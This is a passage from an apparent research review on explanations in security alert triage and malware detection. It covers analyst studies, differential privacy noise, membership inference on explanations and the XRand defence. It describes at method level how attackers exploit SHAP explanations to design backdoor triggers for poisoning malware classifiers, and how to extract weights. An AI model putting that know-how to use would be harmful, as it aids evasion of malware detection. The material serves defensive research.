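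Rastogi and colleagues reached more analysts, collecting 248 survey responses and interviewing 24 people (nine in tier 1, eleven in tier 2 and four in tier 3). The interviewees wanted short summaries, next steps and indicators of compromise (traces of an attack, such as a known malicious address). They rarely mentioned using graphs of feature contributions while an alert was live. One tier 2 analyst would look at detailed feature scores only after the main analysis and the recommended actions. Tier 3 analysts wanted to see inside the model, including its uncertainty and how its behaviour changed over time.

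Rastogi and colleagues summarise these views in a curve that shows trust rising and then falling as explanations become more detailed. They split the interviews into short statements, coded each for the level of trust and the complexity of the explanation, and averaged the trust scores at each level of complexity. For example, they coded an analyst's promise to trust a system that quickly summarised threats as trust at moderate complexity. The curve is therefore based on what people said about trust and includes no measurements of speed or accuracy. More trust is also not always better, since participants were willing to accept less accurate systems if the explanations seemed relevant and well supported.

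Rastogi and colleagues also report a simulation in which a layered interface cut average triage time from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes per alert. They describe the set-up in one sentence and don't give the number of analysts, so the result adds little.

### What happens to their decisions

The most careful experiment comes from fraud detection, where analysts also review cases that a model has flagged. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) worked with three professional fraud analysts and real online purchases. The analysts could approve a purchase, reject it or pass it to a senior colleague. They saw either the purchase data alone, the data with the model's risk score, or both with a top-k rationale naming six features. Colours showed whether each feature pointed towards fraud or away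 from it. One control condition used randomly chosen features, and another used plainly irrelevant ones, such as the seconds on the purchase's timestamp. Each condition covered 500 purchases, and the decision times include ten minutes for every case that an analyst passed on.

| What the analysts saw | Average seconds per case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase data | 79.2 | 76.6% |
| Data and score | 51.3 | 82.2% |
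| Data, score and SHAP features | 67.3 | 81.9% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter features | 65.6 | 80.9% |
| Data, score and LIME features | 57.7 | 83.2% |
| Data, score and random features | 56.3 | 82.7% |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 62.2 | 81.2% |

The score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Adding features slowed them down without significantly changing their accuracy or the main measure, revenue lost to wrong decisions. The genuine explanations did no better than the random ones, but they did make the analysts feel better informed. The analysts were sure of 27% to 36% of their decisions with genuine explanations, against 24% with the score alone.

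An earlier experiment by Jesus and colleagues, with the same three analysts, found that explanations improved accuracy. In that study, half the purchases were fraudulent (compared with 15% in reality), the analysts could not pass cases on, and errors counted equally whatever the item's price. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed all three, but every analyst in their experiment saw the data first, then the score, then the explanations, so practice may account for some of the differences. The 500 cases per condition may also have been too few to detect a real gain of a few percentage points.

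Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, similarly found that SHAP explanations influenced how participants reasoned about alerts, but that their performance did not differ significantly with and without them. The model's confidence score remained a leading source of evidence.

The score seems to help analysts most, but exact scores also leak a lot of information. Showing broad bands instead of exact numbers might keep most of the benefit, but that is a guess. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, advises against plain high-risk and low-risk labels, arguing that they lead people to accept or reject a verdict too early. Her experiment showed only continuous scales, so it did not test such labels.

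Rajhans, who works at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, had twelve analysts and twelve graduate students each sort 16 simulated security alerts into real threats, benign anomalies and false positives. Each person saw four alerts with each style of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct | Seconds per alert | Reported workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Two or three sentences of reasoning | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
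| Counterfactual, with sliders to try changes | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar, with reasoning on request | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

Analysts were more accurate with counterfactuals than with the confidence bar or the prose alone, although counterfactuals took longest and felt like the most work. Counterfactuals also reveal the decision boundary. Analysts did at least as well with the confidence bar and reasoning on request, so on these alerts a vendor could have dropped the counterfactuals without losing accuracy. Prose alone was quick to read, but novices sometimes accepted it uncritically.

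The 17-point gain from adding reasoning to a confidence bar seems to contradict the fraud experiment. The fraud result deserves more weight as a test of feature lists, since it used professionals, real cases and a control with random explanations, which Rajhans lacked. Each of her percentages is based on 96 decisions, half of them by students, and a fixed template generated the system's advice. The two results may still be compatible, because her prose explanations began with an observation about the alert and so could help people understand the event, whereas a list of six features mostly repeated data the fraud analysts already had on screen.

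*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes a much larger trial on security work, in which 167 security analysts each worked through a queue of 25 emails. One group of 56 saw an AI agent's verdicts, a brief rationale for each, and a note that 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. Because the group received all three together, the trial cannot isolate the rationale's effect.

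Measuring analysts' accuracy also misses part of what an explanation is for. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), twelve full-time analysts at a European SOC reviewed six cases built from the SOC's own alarms, judged whether each alarm was true or false, and wrote down why. They were right 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but only 39% of their written reasons matched the real cause. In one case, an internal machine seemed to be probing the network, but the company's equipment list identified it as a vulnerability scanner doing its scheduled work. Some participants complained of missing information although they had all the necessary tools. Neither expertise nor self-confidence predicted who would give the right reason.

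A coarser explanation might therefore leave analysts' verdicts unchanged but make their reasons less accurate. An experiment that records only verdicts would not detect this. The problem would appear later, when a tier 2 analyst inherits a case that lists the wrong cause.

### The missing comparison

No published controlled study appears to have compared a top-k or category-level rationale with a full attribution on security alerts. The fraud experiment compared six features with none, and Rajhans did not test attributions. Moosmann and colleagues reviewed the literature up to 2025 and found 55 papers with user studies. Of these, 34 relied on interviews, seven ran exercises in the field, and only 14 stated that all their participants worked in SOCs. In their 2026 survey of 87 core studies of AI for screening alerts, Ndichu and colleagues found that only a small subset offered evidence from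 working SOCs.

A direct test would show analysts the same alerts with a category, a short list or a full attribution, and score both their verdicts and their reasons. Detecting a five-point difference when accuracy is around 80% would take roughly 1,000 independent decisions per format, about ten times as many as Rajhans had.

Research outside security hints that short lists of features may lose little. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) reports an eye-tracking study of crime analysts using a tool for linking offences. Of the five features that contributed most to the tool's score, the analysts cared mainly about the two they already knew. They also wanted to filter out features that had no bearing on their decision. If malware analysts behave the same way, they would lose little if a vendor dropped an obscure feature, such as one of EMBER2024's byte counts. But an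 unfamiliar feature may carry information that the model has learned to use and the analyst doesn't have, and ignoring the feature would lose that information.

### Access by role

If the tiers need different amounts of detail, a vendor could give everyone the category and reserve the features for verified investigators. One manager interviewed by Mink and colleagues asked for something similar. He worried about giving away intellectual property, so he wanted to redact parts of an explanation and vary access by how much the vendor trusted the customer. Sophos and VirusTotal already restrict details by subscription.

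Rastogi and colleagues propose CORTEX, a design with an access controller that adjusts the detail of explanations to the analyst's tier. For a phishing email, a tier 1 analyst would see a label, a threat score of 91 out of 100, a one-line reason and advice to isolate the device. A tier 2 analyst would also see a timeline, the importance of the affected machine and the grounds for detection. A tier 3 analyst would see all of this plus feature attributions, the type of model and the data used to train it.

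CORTEX is meant to spare analysts from overload, but giving them less to read does not always limit leakage. Its shortest view includes an exact score, while the longer tier 2 timeline mostly contains facts the attacker already knows, such as when the email arrived and when somebody opened it. A vendor concerned with secrecy would therefore share evidence about the event freely but be careful with anything that describes the model, even a single number. For tier 1, that could mean showing a category, the observed behaviour and a broad confidence band.

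Access by role is weak against an attacker who is also a customer. Customers normally decide which of their SOC employees count as threat hunters, so someone who buys a subscription to study the detector can hold every role at once. The vendor has to verify the organisation as well as the job title, but a criminal group may have a registered company or a stolen account at a genuine customer.

Restricting access reduces the number of people who see the features but not how much each can learn. One full attribution can reveal the toy scanner's weights. Extracting a real model's weights would take many more, but a paying customer has a legitimate reason to request them. Reports given to verified readers can also leak.

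Verification still helps, because it attaches a name to each request. Rajhans recommends recording which explanations an analyst opened before deciding, so that the organisation can show it took care. A vendor could use the same record to find out who had read a leaked report. Verification would also make an attack riskier, since the attacker could lose an identity and not just an email address.

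Customers may not welcome the restrictions. Only four of the 18 practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed mentioned resistance to attack as an important factor in choosing a tool. A vendor that withholds features for security is protecting something most buyers do not ask about, and a competitor's console may show more.

### The cost at each tier

Tier 1 analysts would probably lose little if products stopped showing feature scores. Both the interviews and the fraud experiment support this, but attributions might help more with malware, because a compiled program is harder for a person to read than a purchase. Losing the confidence score as well would probably hurt. In the fraud experiment, the score raised accuracy by 5.6 percentage points and saved 28 seconds per case, partly because analysts passed fewer cases on. We don't know how much of this benefit would remain if the vendor showed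 bands instead of exact scores.

For tier 2, how much analysts lose depends on whether the category comes with evidence. From the label "hiding code", a responder knows what kind of behaviour to look for, but not which process received the injected thread. If the console lists that process, the responder can do without the weights. If it doesn't, the responder has to find the process again. Checking is already a burden with other tools. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, analysed 892 Reddit posts by security practitioners and found persistent complaints about the effort of verifying a language model's output. Interviews provide good evidence that responders want context, but nobody seems to have measured how much time they lose without it.

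Tier 3 analysts have the most to lose, because they correct the detector as well as use it. Suppose the toy scanner flags a harmless in-house program that is packed and unsigned and has none of the other four traits. The program scores 0.3, just over the threshold, and the scanner prints "file identity" because the missing signature and version information together contribute 1.52. The label hides that packing contributes 1.05, far more than the missing signature's 0.40. An analyst who read only the label might sign the program and stop the alarm, but would not learn that the scanner is likely to flag other packed in-house tools.

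The vendor's own staff could investigate such cases, but with a delay. A manager told Mink and colleagues that when an alert puzzles his team, they look for the person who wrote the rule and ask what it means. With a vendor's model, that person works for another company. The evidence for tier 3's needs is thin. It comes mainly from four interviews and from Rajhans' advice to let senior analysts open the raw feature contributions, and her experiment did not test that advice.

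## Adding random noise to explanations

Coarser explanations remove detail for everyone, including the threat hunters who need it most. Random noise keeps a number beside every feature but makes each number somewhat wrong. The errors must be small enough to leave the explanation readable and large enough to keep an outsider from drawing firm conclusions. Whether this is possible depends on what the vendor wants to hide and how many answers an outsider can collect.

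### The formal guarantee

Differential privacy gives "enough noise" a precise meaning. Let M be a randomised procedure that computes a result from protected data, and let D and D′ be two versions of the data that differ in one item. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if every such pair and every set S of possible results satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε is the privacy budget, and δ is a small allowance for results that break the limit ε sets. If δ is zero and the budget is 0.1, the presence of the item makes no result more than 11% likelier. A budget of 1 allows a factor of 2.7, and a budget of 8 allows a factor of about 3,000, which guarantees almost no privacy. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets δ to one in a million and follows a convention that calls budgets up to 1 strong and up to 10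 reasonable.

The amount of noise a budget requires depends on the sensitivity, which is the most the exact answer can change when one protected item changes. For a list of numbers, this is the largest possible sum of the absolute changes in all of them. The simplest method adds a random error to each number, drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale b = sensitivity / ε. The scale sets the typical size of the errors, and the likelihood of an error falls by a factor of e for every b of distance from zero. Changing the exact answer by the full sensitivity therefore changes the likelihood of any published list by at most a factor of e^ε, so the guarantee holds with δ = 0.

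For Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, sensitivity is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For budgets up to 1, a standard deviation of sensitivity × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε is enough. Gaussian noise needs a δ above zero, but it suits long lists. If all 2,568 features of an EMBER2024 detector could change by the same amount, the summed sensitivity would be about 51 times the Gaussian one.

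### What the noise protects

The definition doesn't specify the protected item, so the vendor has to choose it, and the choice changes the amount of noise enormously. The table applies four choices to the toy scanner with a budget of 1. The sizes of the scanner's six weights add up to 8.0.

| Protected item | Furthest the six SHAP values can move in total | Standard deviation of the Laplace noise |
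|---|---|---|
| One of 1,000 ordinary programs used to compute the averages | 0.008 | 0.011 |
| Whether the explained file sets an autorun key | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| All six traits of the explained file | 8.0 | 11.3 |
| The scanner's weights, if each could lie anywhere from −2 to +2 | 17.2 | 24.3 |

Protecting the programs behind the averages takes very little noise, because one program in 1,000 barely changes an average. But that noise does not protect the scanner, because an outsider who divides the noisy value for the autorun key by 0.9 still gets the weight of 2.0 to within a few hundredths.

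Protecting the whole explained file requires noise about six times as large as the biggest SHAP value, 1.80. This version is called local differential privacy because it protects each input separately. It would hide a confidential document's features from someone who stole the report, but the analyst could not read the report either. The weights are still not secret, because an outsider who submits a known file often enough can average the noise away.

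The table omits a fifth possible item, a training record, because nobody can say in general how far one record moves the weights of a model trained in the usual way. Special training methods can limit that movement. The resulting guarantee covers only the record, so a vendor could publish every weight of the model without breaking the guarantee.

Only the last row of the table concerns the secrecy of the model, and there the noise overwhelms the explanation. This is expected because an explanation that looks nearly the same whatever the model's weights are can't show an analyst which features the scanner relied on.

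### Asking again

A vendor might compromise by having the scanner add Laplace noise of scale 1 to each SHAP value, though the table doesn't justify this choice. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.41, which is larger than every value in the toy file's explanation except the autorun key's 1.80. In about a third of individual answers, the missing version information (1.12) would outrank the autorun key.

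An outsider who sends the same file 100 times and gets fresh noise each time can average the answers. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so it falls from 1.41 for one answer to 0.14 for 100. That is enough to tell 1.80 from 1.12 easily, but telling 1.12 from the remote thread's 1.08 would take around 10,000 answers. If queries are unlimited, fresh noise therefore hurts the analyst, who normally reads one answer, more than it hurts a patient outsider.

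The privacy budget tracks this. If each answer uses ε, k answers use at most kε. With noise of scale 1, the budget for hiding the toy file's traits is 8 per answer and 800 for the hundred, so the guarantee was nearly meaningless after one answer. The budget for hiding one of the 1,000 programs behind the averages is 0.8 for the same hundred answers, which counts as strong protection. The outsider has learned most of the ranking in both cases.

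Adding up the privacy losses of many small answers overstates the total, because the losses vary randomly and partly cancel out. A tighter theorem shows that the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers. For 1,500 answers with a privacy budget of 0.01 each, addition gives 15, while the theorem gives about 2.4 if the vendor accepts a δ of one in ten million. The total still grows without limit, so a vendor that wants to keep the guarantee must eventually stop giving fresh answers. If all customers share one budget, an outsider could use it up.

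Storing one noisy answer per input and returning it every time stops the simplest averaging. This fails if the store matches files by their exact contents, since adding one byte makes a new file. Matching files by their features works better, but the toy scanner still has 64 possible combinations of traits, each with its own noise. Subtracting the average answer for the 32 combinations without a trait from the average for the 32 with it gives the trait's weight with an error of about 0.35. That is probably enough to tell the autorun key (2.0) from the missing signature (0.8). A real detector has far more combinations to average over.

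### Private local explanations

Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020), in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, built the privacy budget into the explanation method. Their method resembles LIME. It fits a linear function to a set of records that the model has labelled, called the explanation dataset, and gives more weight to records near the input being explained. The function's coefficients are the explanation. The guarantee protects any one record in the explanation dataset across a whole sequence of queries.

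The method finds the coefficients step by step. At each step it computes, for each of the m records, the direction that would improve the fit, then averages these directions and adds Gaussian noise. If the weight given to distant records falls fast enough, a single record can shift the average by at most a constant divided by m, so less noise is needed when there are more records. Patel and colleagues proved that the extra error grows roughly with √n / (mε), where n is the number of features.

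They tested this on 1.5 million census records, about 8.8 million film reviews and 12,156 images of faces. On the reviews, with a budget of about 0.1 per explanation, the private method shared an average of 3.9 of its top five words with LIME. On the faces, with far fewer records and 2,304 pixels per image, the explanations looked meaningful only with budgets above 0.07. A malware vendor with millions of labelled files would be closer to the film review case, so it could protect those files with fairly little loss in the quality of its explanations.

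The adaptive version saves privacy budget by reusing its past explanations, which uses no more budget because they are already public. If a new input is close enough to one already explained from scratch, the method returns the old explanation. Otherwise it looks for an old explanation that fits the new input fairly well and starts the search from there. Most of the budget was used in the first 100 or so queries. After 4,500 queries, the researchers stopped consulting the dataset and answered another 4,500 from past explanations alone, which used no more budget but produced larger errors.

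Reusing answers for nearby inputs also limits how much noise an attacker can average out by submitting slightly altered files. But an analyst examining a new malware variant may get an explanation of its predecessor, which could miss the one feature that changed. The scheme is not meant to keep the model secret, since Patel and colleagues put model reconstruction outside their scope.

### Training the model privately

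A vendor can instead add the noise during training. The usual algorithm, DP-SGD, limits how much each training record can influence an update of the model and adds noise to the update. Everything computed from the finished model then has the same privacy guarantee, a property called post-processing. Any given set of explanations arises only from a certain set of models, so if a training record barely affects the probability of getting one of those models, it barely affects the probability of getting one of those explanations. Repeated queries therefore cause no further privacy loss.

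The argument holds only if the explanation uses the model alone. SHAP values also need an average program for comparison, and a vendor that computes the averages from its training files is using protected data again. That use needs its own noise, which would be tiny in the toy scanner.

Protecting training data by adding noise to the explanations of an ordinary model is much harder. Patel and colleagues proved a bound for this case, but the privacy budget for the training data grows in proportion to m, the size of the explanation dataset. With a million records and a budget of 0.1, the training-data budget would be on the order of 100,000. They argue that no better bound is possible in general, since one could design a training process in which a single record decides every label.

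Private training often damages the model. Patel and colleagues trained networks for two tasks with two possible answers each and got these test accuracies:

| Task | No privacy | ε = 10 | ε = 2 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 83.6% | 81% | 74% | 52% |
| Facial expressions | 84.3% | 80% | 62% | 51% |

At a budget of 0.5, the models performed barely better than chance, and their explanations attributed influence to random parts of the image. At a budget of 10, the explanations highlighted sensible areas such as the lips. The explanations were faithful at both budgets, but those at 0.5 were of little use because the models performed so poorly.

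Later work mostly agrees. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* found that accuracy fell by up to 37 percentage points, with the largest loss on credit records at a privacy budget of 0.01. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) cites Liu and colleagues' finding that DP-SGD weakened membership attacks but severely harmed both accuracy and explanations. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) concludes that privately trained models do not suit the common explanation methods, and proposes keeping the ordinary model and adding Laplace noise to its explanations.

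The damage depends on how one measures feature importance. *Towards Explainable Federated Learning* (2026) studied models made of decision trees. When importance was measured by how well each feature's splits separate the classes, private training reordered the most important features and spread importance across all of them. The SHAP values shifted less. A threat hunter who uses feature rankings to correct a detector could therefore notice the change with one measure and miss it with the other.

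### Which explanations give away training records

Most experiments with noise test whether it prevents membership inference. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2021) showed how an explanation can reveal that a record was in the training data. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training records. Far from the boundary, a small change to a feature hardly moves the score, so gradients are small and vary little across features. Their attack classifies a record as a member if the variance of its explanation falls below a threshold.

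The attack worked on shopping records with 600 features and hospital records with 6,170, where the models had memorised much of their training data. The hospital model was 98% accurate on its training data and 52% accurate on test data. The attack failed on images, where the variance differs too much from one image to the next, and on two datasets with few features. In synthetic data, the link between variance and membership appeared mainly when records had between 1,000 and 10,000 features. EMBER2024's 2,568 features fall in that range, though a detector that generalises well should leak less. When attackers could also see the model's error on each record, Shokri and colleagues found no sign that explanations leaked anything more.

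LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, looked safe in those experiments, but both leaked in *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026), which attacked 15 explanation methods on three image datasets. The attacker trains a substitute model, computes its explanations for members and non-members, and trains a second model to distinguish the two groups using only the explanations. The table shows the share of members the attacker caught while wrongly flagging one non-member in a thousand, for a selection of methods before and after the paper's defence.

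| Explanation method | Everyday objects, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | Everyday objects, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | Traffic signs (GTSRB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5.0% → 0.0% | 11.8% → 0.1% | 28.8% → 0.3% |
| LIME | 10.3% → 0.1% | 10.3% → 1.1% | 21.5% → 0.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 10.4% → 0.8% | 10.4% → 0.6% | 6.3% → 0.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.9% → 0.3% | 16.4% → 4.0% | 43.5% → 15.9% |
| Anchors | 45.4% → 14.2% | 43.3% → 20.0% | 80.8% → 0.0% |
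| Occlusion | 1.1% → 0.1% | 0.6% → 0.2% | 0.5% → 0.2% |

Ben Hmida and colleagues blame leakage mainly on gradient-based methods, because these respond strongly to small input changes and produce outliers. Their results only partly support this. Anchors, which finds a small set of conditions that is enough to fix the prediction, uses no gradients but leaked most on two of the three datasets. They also blame sparsity, meaning that an explanation has only a few large values, and this seems to fit Anchors better. Short lists of reasons may also leak, since they are sparse by design.

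The test favored the attack because the substitute model's training data was a subset of the real model's and the researchers reported the best of 20 runs. With separate training data, the catch rate fell from 10.4% to 5.7% for SmoothGrad and from 10.3% to 4.6% for LIME, but barely changed for SHAP.

The defence takes two forms. For methods with settings, such as the number of image segments in SHAP, a search over about 20 combinations looks for low leakage and a stable explanation. For methods without settings, it changes the finished attribution in three steps:

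1. It clips extreme values to a fixed range, so that members don't stand out by size.
2. It sets weak values to zero, which removes faint but consistent patterns.
3. It adds Gaussian noise, with the amount chosen by the same kind of search.

Ben Hmida and colleagues report that this cut leakage by 46.5% to 95%, with an average utility loss of at most 3.3%. They measured utility by how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, after rejecting a fidelity measure that gave inconsistent scales. An explainer that returned the same list for every file would therefore score perfectly. They acknowledge that the noise improved the score in many cases, and the 3.3% matches the average loss over the eight of 45 cases in which the score got worse. The experiment shows that the hardened explanations are mostly stable, but not whether they still point to the features the model used.

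The defence has no formal guarantee, and the search tuned it against the researchers' own attack. Differentially private training has a guarantee, but a weak one when the privacy budget ε is large. The guarantee limits the share of members an attacker can catch to e^ε times the false-accusation rate, plus δ. At a false-accusation rate of one in a thousand, a budget of 1 limits this share to about 0.3%. The privately trained models in the comparison had budgets of 8 to 10, for which the formula gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit. Private training reduced leakage for most explanation methods, but the attack still caught between 42% and 67% of members from Anchors explanations.

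*Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (Gul and Homayounvala, 2026) tested noise on SHAP values in a simulation of three banks that train a joint model without pooling their records. The researchers capped the norm of each list of 40 SHAP values and added Laplace noise with a stated privacy budget of 1.2. A membership attack was right 61.67% of the time on a single central model and 49.75% on the noisy explanations, where guessing gives 50%. Eight of the ten most influential features stayed in the top ten. Adding noise with the same stated budget to the model's internal values also stopped the attack, but left the model no better than chance.

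Most of that improvement came from combining the three banks' models, which had already brought the attack down to 51.58%. With 1,200 test cases, that is within the margin of error of guessing. The result also comes from a single run against an attacker who did not retrain on noisy explanations. The stated privacy budget is doubtful because Gul and Homayounvala limited the Euclidean length of each list, which suits Gaussian noise, but added Laplace noise, which needs a limit on the sum of the absolute changes. With 40 features, the real budget for hiding one explained transaction could be as high as about 15.

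### Hiding the explained input

Private training protects only training records, so it does little to stop an attacker from recovering the input behind someone else's explanation. *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* (2024), which covers Luo and colleagues' attack on commercial services, adds that making Shapley values reveal less about the features also makes them less useful, because they describe those features.

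*Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* compared defences against attribute inference, in which the attacker guesses a hidden property such as a person's sex or race from the explanation of that person's record. Across four datasets of personal records and four explanation methods, adding noise to the finished explanations reduced the attack's success in 119 of 128 cases, by up to 49% and often to near the level of guessing. Private training reduced it in 44% of cases, and smaller privacy budgets did not help more. Training on synthetic records reduced it in 48%.

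Faithfulness scores mostly stayed close to their original values, which is surprising because the noise removed so much information about the input. The scores may not be sensitive to this kind of damage. Noise of a randomly chosen size often did better than noise calibrated to a budget of 1, so the measured protection did not depend on the formal guarantee.

Noise can also be designed for a particular attack. In *Learning to Generate Inversion-Resistant Model Explanations*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained two neural networks against each other. One learns to reconstruct an image from its explanation, while the other learns to make the reconstruction fail by changing the explanation as little as possible. The finished defence, GNIME, keeps only the second network, and the service runs every explanation through it.

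When the service released a type of attribution called LRP without a defence, a separate classifier recognised 21.5% of the reconstructed faces. Random noise of matching size lowered this to 15.6%, and GNIME lowered it to 3.3%. An attacker who saw only predictions reached 2.2%, so GNIME removed nearly all the extra leakage from the explanations. Jeong and colleagues trained a new attack on the altered explanations each time, which is a stronger test than using a fixed attacker. GNIME's output is a fixed function of the explanation and the prediction, so an attacker cannot average out the noise by repeating a query.

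The altered explanations still highlighted similar parts of the images, though less so for faces, where the similarity score for LRP was 0.67 out of 1. Jeong and colleagues give no formal guarantee for GNIME, and a different reconstruction method might succeed where theirs failed. They also exclude attackers who copy the model and compute clean explanations from the copy, which they treat as a problem for defences against model extraction. A version for malware would have to work on features such as string matches and header values, where a small change isn't invisible as it is in a picture.

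### Private counterfactuals

Counterfactuals need separate treatment because noise can make them false. Ben Hmida and colleagues mention an algorithm by Yang and colleagues that generates counterfactuals under differential privacy. Differential privacy can hide whether a given record helped to produce a counterfactual, but the counterfactual still has to reverse the verdict. The toy scanner gives a packed, unsigned file with none of the other traits a score of 0.3, and signing it lowers the score to −0.5. The advice to sign the file is correct whichever records the vendor used, and a malware author can learn from it exactly where to cross the boundary. If noise made the advice wrong, the malware author could find out by submitting the changed file.

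Noise that hides records or inputs does little to protect the detector itself. Oksuz and colleagues report that adding simple noise to explanations changed the accuracy of one extraction attack by at most 0.65 percentage points.

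## XRand: swapping the important features of a malware classifier

XRand hides which few features matter most to a malware classifier across all files, because knowing them helps an attacker plant a backdoor trigger. This is a narrower goal than hiding a detector's weights, which requires so much noise that the explanations become unreadable.

### Backdoors guided by explanations

Vendors need tens or hundreds of millions of labelled files, so many train partly on files that the public submits to scanning services. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, studied how an attacker can exploit this. A pool of antivirus engines labels the files, so the attacker can't choose the labels. Instead, the attacker submits harmless programs that carry a chosen pattern, and the engines correctly label them benign. A model trained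 on these files learns to treat the pattern as a sign that a file is harmless, and later classifies malware that carries it as benign.

One file's SHAP values show only what mattered for that file, so Severi and colleagues added up each feature's SHAP values over many files to find influential features for the trigger. They tested the attack on LightGBM, a model that combines many small decision trees, and let the attacker alter any feature and poison 1% of the training files. A trigger of eight of the EMBER dataset's 2,351 features cut the model's accuracy on malware carrying it from 100% to below 3%. Accuracy on ordinary files fell by less than 0.1% on average, so a vendor would hardly have noticed.

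### Two steps

*XRAND* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2023) assumes a cloud scanner that returns a full list of SHAP values with every verdict. The attacker can query the scanner freely and submit training files.

The vendor carries out step 1 once. It adds up the SHAP values over its own training files and ranks the features by how strongly they favour a benign verdict. Each of the top k features then either keeps its place or trades places with one of the τ features ranked just below the top k. For the feature at rank i:

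P(keep) = e^β / (e^β + τ − 1)

P(swap with j) = (τ − 1) / (e^β + τ − 1) × sᵢⱼ, where sᵢⱼ = exp(−Δᵢⱼ) / Σₜ exp(−Δᵢₜ)

The sum runs over the τ candidates. Δᵢⱼ is the average change that the swap causes in a quantity called the explanation loss, so less damaging swaps are likelier. The loss treats an explanation as a simple linear function g′ that imitates the model f near the file x:

L(x) = Σ_z (g′(z) − f(z))² × exp(−‖z − x‖² / σ²)

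Here z runs over artificial variants of the file, and the exponential gives the closest variants the most weight. The privacy budget enters through a cap on β:

β ≤ εᵢ + ln(τ − 1) + ln(minⱼ sᵢⱼ)

εᵢ is the part of the budget spent on feature i, and the parts add up to the total.

Step 2 runs for every explanation the scanner returns. The software computes the ordinary SHAP values, then looks for a small correction that puts the swapped features in their new order while keeping the loss small. Each feature that moves must get a value between those of its new neighbours. The other features keep their exact values.

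Suppose the toy scanner ranks features in the order of the toy file's SHAP values, the vendor protects only the top feature, and the draw swaps it with the fourth. The autorun key must then drop from 1.80 to at most 1.08, the remote thread's value, and packing must rise from 1.05 to at least 1.12, the value for missing version information. With the smallest such changes, the six values add up to 5.34 instead of 5.99, so they no longer account for the score.

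Summing many explanations doesn't undo this, because if packing scores at least as high as version information in every released list, it also scores at least as high in any sum of those lists.

### How often a top feature keeps its place

Nguyen and colleagues don't give the resulting probabilities, but their formulas can be used to calculate them. The table assumes k = 10, τ = 50, a budget split evenly over the ten features, and equal losses for all swaps. Under these assumptions, a feature's chance of keeping its place is e^εᵢ / (e^εᵢ + 50).

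| Total budget | Budget per feature | Keeps its place | Swaps with any particular one of the 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.2% | 1.96% |
| 10 | 1 | 5.2% | 1.90% |
| 20 | 2 | 12.9% | 1.74% |
| 50 | 5 | 74.8% | 0.50% |

The top features are most likely to stay in the top ten when the losses are equal, because unequal losses lower the cap on β. So even with a budget of 10, XRand moves nearly all of the ten most important features out of the top ten.

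### Results on malware

Nguyen and colleagues ran the backdoor attack using XRand's explanations and poisoned 1% of the training files. They measured attack success as the share of malware that the clean model detects but the poisoned model misses once the malware carries the trigger.

| Files | Number of features | Classifier | Trigger size | Budget | Attack success with XRand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
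| Windows programs (EMBER) | 2,351 | LightGBM | 10 | 1 | 10.2% |
| Windows programs (EMBER) | 2,351 | Neural network | 16 | 10 | 5.3% |
| PDF documents (Contagio) | 135 | Random forest | 30 | 10 | 9.6% |
| Android apps (Drebin) | 545,333 | Linear model | 30 | 10 | 7% |

Without XRand, the attack on LightGBM succeeded 77.8% of the time, so the defence removed most of the attack's effect. The test favoured the attacker by allowing any feature in the trigger.

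Other choices in the tests also favoured the defence. On EMBER, Nguyen and colleagues set k equal to the size of the attacker's trigger, which a real vendor wouldn't know. They also describe an attacker who picks the features that most favour a benign verdict, whereas Severi and colleagues' most effective attack on LightGBM ranked features by the size of their influence in either direction. XRand does not move the features that point strongly towards malware. The attacker in these tests also did not account for the swaps when using the explanations.

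Nguyen and colleagues add two certificates. One estimates how many poisoned training files it would take to change a given verdict. It applies to an ensemble of many models that learn from random samples of the training files and then vote. The vendor computes how many poisoned files the verdict can withstand with and without the outside submissions, then takes the difference. Each number is a lower bound, and the difference between two lower bounds is not generally a bound, although Nguyen and colleagues argue that theirs is tight.

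The other certificate concerns scanning. It covers a classifier that adds random noise to its input, and it guarantees that a trigger below a certain size cannot change the verdict. With budgets from 0.1 to 1, the method certified correct verdicts for 89.17% and 90.42% of test files, against 50% for an alternative method. A classifier that always gave the same answer would also score 50% on a test set split evenly between malware and benign files, as EMBER's is.

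One step in the derivation is doubtful because it uses the average change in the explanations as the sensitivity, whereas differential privacy requires the largest possible change. An average over 2,351 features, nearly all of them unchanged, is far smaller than the maximum. The attack results are therefore better evidence for XRand than the certificates are.

### Whether the explanations stay faithful

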